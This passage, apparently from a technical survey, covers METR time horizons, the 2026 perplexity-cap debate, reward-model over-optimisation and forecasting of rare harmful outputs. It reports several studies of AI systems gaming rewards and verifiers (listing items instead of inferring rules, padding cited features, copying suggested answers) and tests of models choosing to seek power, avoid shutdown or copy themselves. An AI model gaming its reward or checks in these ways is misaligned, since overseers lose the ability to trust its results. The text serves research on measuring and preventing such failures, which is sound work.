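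### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR expresses ability as a length of time, which, unlike points on an index, has a meaning outside the measure itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time t as the measure of difficulty:

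P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind Epoch's index, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores.

The original tasks took people between 1 second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for the horizon of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. METR's first estimates were 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon doubled about every four months between those two models.

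METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier error bars. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks take humans far longer and are often more open-ended, that the doubling time is four months, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

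The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had ignored, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time is less sensitive because multiplying all human times by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

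### Is there a constant risk of failure?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length T, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T is the 50 per cent horizon and the only constant in the formula. Such a curve would arise if a long task were a chain of small steps that all had to succeed, as in the earlier example of an answer ten tokens long. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, t = T·log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32·T. The 99 per cent horizon is 0.0145·T. If horizons double every four months, the frontier should reach a given task length at 80 per cent reliability about six and a half months after reaching it at 50 per cent, and at 99 per cent reliability about two years after.

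METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which can be used to test Ord's formula. The formula predicts that a model's 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15, a ratio of 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27, a ratio of 0.09. The table compares Ord's formula with logistic curves that pass through each model's two horizons.

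| Task length, as a multiple of the 50 per cent horizon | Success at constant risk | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 per cent | 91 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 0.32 | 80 per cent | 76 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 1 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 6 per cent | 20 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | 21 per cent |

The logistic curves are flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a constant risk would produce, especially for the newer model. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon was very uncertain, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and the choice of a logistic curve affects the figures far from the horizon. Still, the constant-risk formula fits the older model reasonably well and the newer one badly.

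Constant risk could still hold on each task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 50 per cent on tasks of about 45 minutes and 80 per cent on tasks of about 10 minutes. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.22, even though every task follows Ord's formula exactly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length would flatten the curve. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would also flatten it, because a mistake would no longer mean failing the task.

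### What the tasks leave out

Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI model. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need much more specialised knowledge. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better knowledge of machine learning as much as an ability to keep working without error.

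*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as its horizon passed from 2 to 30 minutes.

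Nearly all of METR's original tasks were software or research tasks whose results a program could check, which METR named as an important limitation. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so a horizon measured on such tasks may overstate ability on others.

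Some forecasters convert a model's score on Epoch's index into a METR horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated this way with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies measured messier work by different methods, so the ratios do not show that METR's figures are wrong on METR's tasks. But they are a reason for caution about converting one fitted summary into another and applying the result to real projects.

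### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In late 2026 a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic turned on whether pretraining loss, the best-understood coarse variable of all, could serve as a summary of ability. On 30 November, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, and require safeguards before each step up. The suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued eight days earlier that companies should compare their models by perplexity,

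perplexity = e^L,

where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2.5 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones.

Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is what to track. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its internal code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.69), and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.14) started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until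 February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in the same data GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. Perplexity therefore misses most of OpenAI's progress in that period, which must have come from training after pretraining. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

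Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train or evaluate, and a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures, which measure ability with Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

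| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Models with equal loss tend to score alike right after pretraining, but loss alone doesn't determine the score after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table and still scores below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning.

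Ivanov measured the size of the missing part in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He predicted the scores of 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch's index from each model's release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained version. Together, the two variables explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

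If the same relation held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the relation would hold, especially if a cap left post-training as the only way to improve. The release date is also a poor variable for an effective theory, because it stands in for everything developers learned about post-training in those 18 months, and nobody knows how fast that knowledge would grow under a cap.

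Kaplan expects companies to respond to a cap by scaling up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief). Kaplan would instead combine measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the cap because it would slow development somewhat and other limits could follow. Pachocki had also acknowledged the gap and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

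Comparing companies is also difficult. Each measures loss on its own private code, so only the trends are comparable. The loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900, and both assign the whole file the same probability, the second has an 11 per cent higher loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A shared dataset and a correction for token length would solve much of this. Ivanov applied such a correction and found that the results hardly depended on whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture.

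A given fall in loss is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on that text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3.

Deliberate gaming would be harder to correct. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual training objective or data that makes prediction worse without making the model less useful. A cap would give developers a reason to keep perplexity high, which the developers of Ivanov's 19 models did not have.

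## Over-optimising a learned reward

A measure that tracks quality well can stop doing so once people optimise it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Researchers have measured this most carefully for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Over-optimisation of reward models was one of the first safety-relevant effects to be described by a simple formula fitted to data.

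Developers need reward models because no program can check whether a summary is useful or advice is sound. They show people pairs of responses, record which they prefer, and train a network, the reward model, to give every response a score r. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to write high-scoring responses.

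The score is only a proxy reward, so a search for high scores finds overrated responses as well as good ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The search also leads to responses unlike any that people compared. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length has stopped helping.

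### A large model in place of human judges

Measuring the effect requires the true reward of many responses, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

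They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called PPO changes the policy's weights. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, "A sponge" had the highest score from a small proxy, and the gold model also scored it well. Among a hundred, the top response was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score below the policy's average.

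### Measuring distance from the starting model

The laws describe how the true reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement:

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the starting model's probability of response x and P(x) is the optimised policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. If a model that chose equally between two answers now picks one of them 90 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2 = 0.37. For small changes it grows as the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, as the distance. In this example d is 0.61.

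For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be estimated from n alone. A response that beats a share u of other responses on the proxy becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence.

### Two laws and their peaks

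With R as the gold reward gained since the start, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d).

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β), and the reward there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is β·d.

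This example uses invented best-of-n values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, with rewards measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches with about 1,400 samples.

| Samples n | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.70 |

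Increasing n far past the peak loses little reward here, because the distance grows so slowly with n. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by this slow growth. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, its reward peaks at 1.01 when d = 4.06 (a KL divergence of 16) and falls back to zero at d = 11.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the result well, though the experiment only extended the KL divergence from about 6 to 10. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

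### What changes the coefficients

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. Their β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. In the example above, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 16 to one of 55, so a small error in β could badly mislead a developer about when to stop.

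Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised the true reward, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance.

The team tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as other safety problems change with model size in mixed ways.

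Developers often add a KL divergence penalty to the reward to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward at any given KL divergence, although the team warns that this result may depend on other training settings.

### What the laws leave out

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. If it shares a mistake with the smaller models, a policy can exploit that mistake without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the experiment omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the laws may fail for policies that can.

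Distance is also an incomplete macrostate, because two policies at the same d can have very different true rewards. Reinforcement learning, for example, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Developers therefore have to measure α and β again for each method, reward model and dataset. This requires many measurements of the true reward, which real projects rarely have.

### Heavy-tailed errors

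The laws imply that a policy close to its starting point is fairly safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 occur in one response in a billion. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises its average proxy reward by more than 1, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If one response in a million instead has an error above a million, the gain is at least as large and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. Under heavy tails, a policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward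 while staying very close to the starting model and not improving in true quality. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

The evidence so far suggests that real reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, and this would raise the reward by about 0.02. They could not search every sequence, and expect that future rewards may have heavier tails, as financial returns do.

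In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more strongly than the KL divergence does. This limit kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL limit did when they deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with chosen tokens.

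Light-tailed errors do not explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy always raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy. If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy. The true reward can fall only if the errors depend on quality, so that whatever earns a response an undeserved score also makes it worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, but nobody has shown why it happens.

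### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarisation, using models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. This win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, much as it does with methods that use a reward model. Many runs that were allowed to move far from the starting model peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

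The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about equally well, so these results do not show which formula is right. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and the largest over-optimised much less. This does not necessarily contradict the weak effect of policy size in the earlier work, because in DPO one network acts as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

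### Newer laws for data, distance and repeated training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this limit is σ·√(2·KL), which is proportional to d, like the first term of both laws. For other distributions, they can estimate the limit before training by scoring samples from the starting model and giving more weight to the high-scoring ones. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses KL divergence inefficiently.

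Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the missing variable, the number of comparisons M. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N normally distributed rewards is only about √(2·log N) standard deviations above average. K should therefore grow with log M, so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more KL divergence.

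They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward, though for the smallest proxy log M did almost as well as √log M. The formula levels off when K exceeds log M but never falls, because the theory assumes the best possible use of the comparisons. It therefore gives an upper limit on the reward but does not explain why the reward declines.

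Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, if the true reward is 1 for responses that the proxy ranks between the top 10 and top 1 per cent or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 for all others, the average rises to 0.72 for best-of-20, falls to 0.32 for best-of-200 and rises to 0.99 for best-of-5,000, so it has two turning points. The average does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

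Many developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances from each round add up. With k rounds, their formula becomes d·(α − β·log d + β·log k), which multiplies the peak reward by k. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small policy and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds helped most.

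### Rewards checked by a program

Policies can also exploit verifiers, the answer-checking programs that replace the reward model in much training on mathematics and code. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, listed the trains one by one instead of finding the rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which lacked such training, did not list them this way.

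Optimising against a verifier can open as large a gap between proxy and true reward as optimising a learned reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to cite the features behind a decision. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. Its score ended at 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67, because the model learned to cite far more features than mattered. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.87.

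No law like that of Gao and colleagues exists yet for verifiers, and the obvious coarse variable, the error rate, predicts the results of training poorly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that different patterns of error can slow learning, halt it early or ruin it, and that the overall error rate does not reliably predict which. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar problem with learned rewards, where reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

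A better judge does not help if the criteria it is given are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which a strong model marks medical answers against a list of criteria. Judges given the list preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges of the same class without the list preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

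Developers can limit the damage by verifying a small share of answers. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on arithmetic with a proxy reward ended up copying a suggested answer that was right only 30 per cent of the time. The proxy score rose to 0.96 while true accuracy fell from a peak of 82 per cent to 32 per cent. Replacing a fifth of the proxy scores with verified ones raised final accuracy only to 45 per cent. A method that used 1,288 verified answers to correct the proxy's errors reached 98 per cent, the same as verifying all 25,600 answers. It also needed 4,096 labels to set up the reward model.

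## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from small tests

Nearly all the laws described so far predict averages, such as average loss, score or reward. A model can do well on average and still give a few dangerous answers. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing some harmful behaviour, a test of a thousand queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, but ten million queries will produce it about ten times. Even a perfect test result rules out very little, since a model that fails once in 333 queries still has a 5 per cent chance of answering a thousand without failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares models that handle 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of queries correctly. Over a million queries the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 10, but a test of a few hundred questions can hardly distinguish them.

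An average failure rate also doesn't show which queries cause the failures. If a million different queries are each sent once, a model with a five-in-a-million chance of failing on each will fail about five times. So will a model that fails half the time on ten of the queries and never on the rest, but a random sample of 1,000 queries would miss all ten about 99 per cent of the time.

To tell these cases apart, a tester needs each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model refuses when tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when each was sampled once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when each was sampled 10,000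 times.

### Why the highest test scores carry information

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. They estimate each query's probability in one of three ways. The fastest is to calculate the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the network but ignores every other wording. They can also calculate the probability of just the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. The most realistic method is to sample many answers and count how many contain the key word, but this takes a lot of compute.

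Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative.

The highest score among 100,000 queries is also the highest of a hundred winners, each the best of 1,000 queries. The pattern of maxima in large samples must therefore be consistent with the pattern in smaller ones. A theorem of extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, uses this to show that if the suitably rescaled maxima settle into any fixed pattern, it must be one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, in which the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ eventually shrinks about exponentially:

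log S(ψ) ≈ a·ψ + b, with a negative.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints the sign of b wrongly in this last formula.) Every tenfold increase in n therefore raises the score by the same amount. In terms of probabilities,

−log Q(n) = C·n^(1/a), with C = e^(b/a),

which is a power law. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

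They justify the Gumbel type by analogy with the scaling laws for loss. The loss on a piece of text is also −log p, and drawing more queries in search of a high p resembles training for longer. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

### A worked example

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −5, and one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million. Then −log Q(100) is 13.8, and each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63.

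| Queries n | −log Q(n) | Elicitation probability Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001 per cent |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 0.016 per cent |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 0.4 per cent |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 11 per cent |
| 10,000,000 | 1.4 | 25 per cent |

The test covers only the first two rows. If the line holds everywhere beyond them, the average probability of a harmful answer over all queries is about 2.4 in a million. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but ten million uses would produce about 24. About 93 per cent of those would come from the riskiest 0.1 per cent of queries.

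The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If a were −10 and the second row stayed the same, the last row would be 3 per cent instead of 25.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so its forecasts depended mainly on ordinary queries.

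They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The queries varied across about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role.

| Quantity forecast | Average error in powers of ten, extreme-value method | Average error in powers of ten, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
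| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50 per cent | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for misuse forecasts in general. If the 72 per cent covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny because each was for one exact sentence. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the method did so in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

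The errors for misaligned choices look small partly because the probabilities were large. A forecast matters most when no test query has had a probability above 50 per cent, and in those cases the error was 0.19 orders of magnitude, against 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

The most realistic check used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries for each substance. The forecasts were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise. Some of the plots did not follow a straight line, and Jones and colleagues warn that a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. In another experiment, they used forecasts to decide which model should search for harmful queries. Those forecasts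 tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range.

The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and the largest query sets reused some queries. Forecasts for billions of uses, which motivated the work, remain untested.

### When the line bends or a kind of query is missing

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above that layer would not detect the drop.

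*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically how such errors arise. Part of the error is noise from the random choice of test queries. With the usual fitting method, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Another part comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if high scores are more common than an exponential tail allows and too high if they are less common.

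The most serious forecasting errors occur when deployment includes a kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. No extrapolation method can predict these failures from the test if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

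Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the second set was only about eight times as large. The queries used by Jones and colleagues may have been easier to extrapolate from because a single model wrote all the queries for a given substance, mostly from one set of instructions.

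To remedy this, they change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores fall on the predicted line, and block changes that would improve the forecast by making a query riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. Because the model is trained to reduce the forecast error, a developer would still have to check the forecast on kinds of prompt that the training did not include.

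Checking the shape of the tail takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored models' replies for toxicity and estimated a number that is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise this number by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 observations in the tail of each sample. Jones and colleagues fit their line to ten points, which can be enough to estimate its slope if the relationship is known to be straight, but is hardly enough to test whether it is.

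Some of Zhou's results do support the straight line. With the toxicity scores rescaled to remove their upper limit, the estimates for four models lay between 0 and −0.18, so the tails were about exponential or slightly lighter. But these scores measured the toxicity of single replies, not elicitation probabilities.

### Users who adapt

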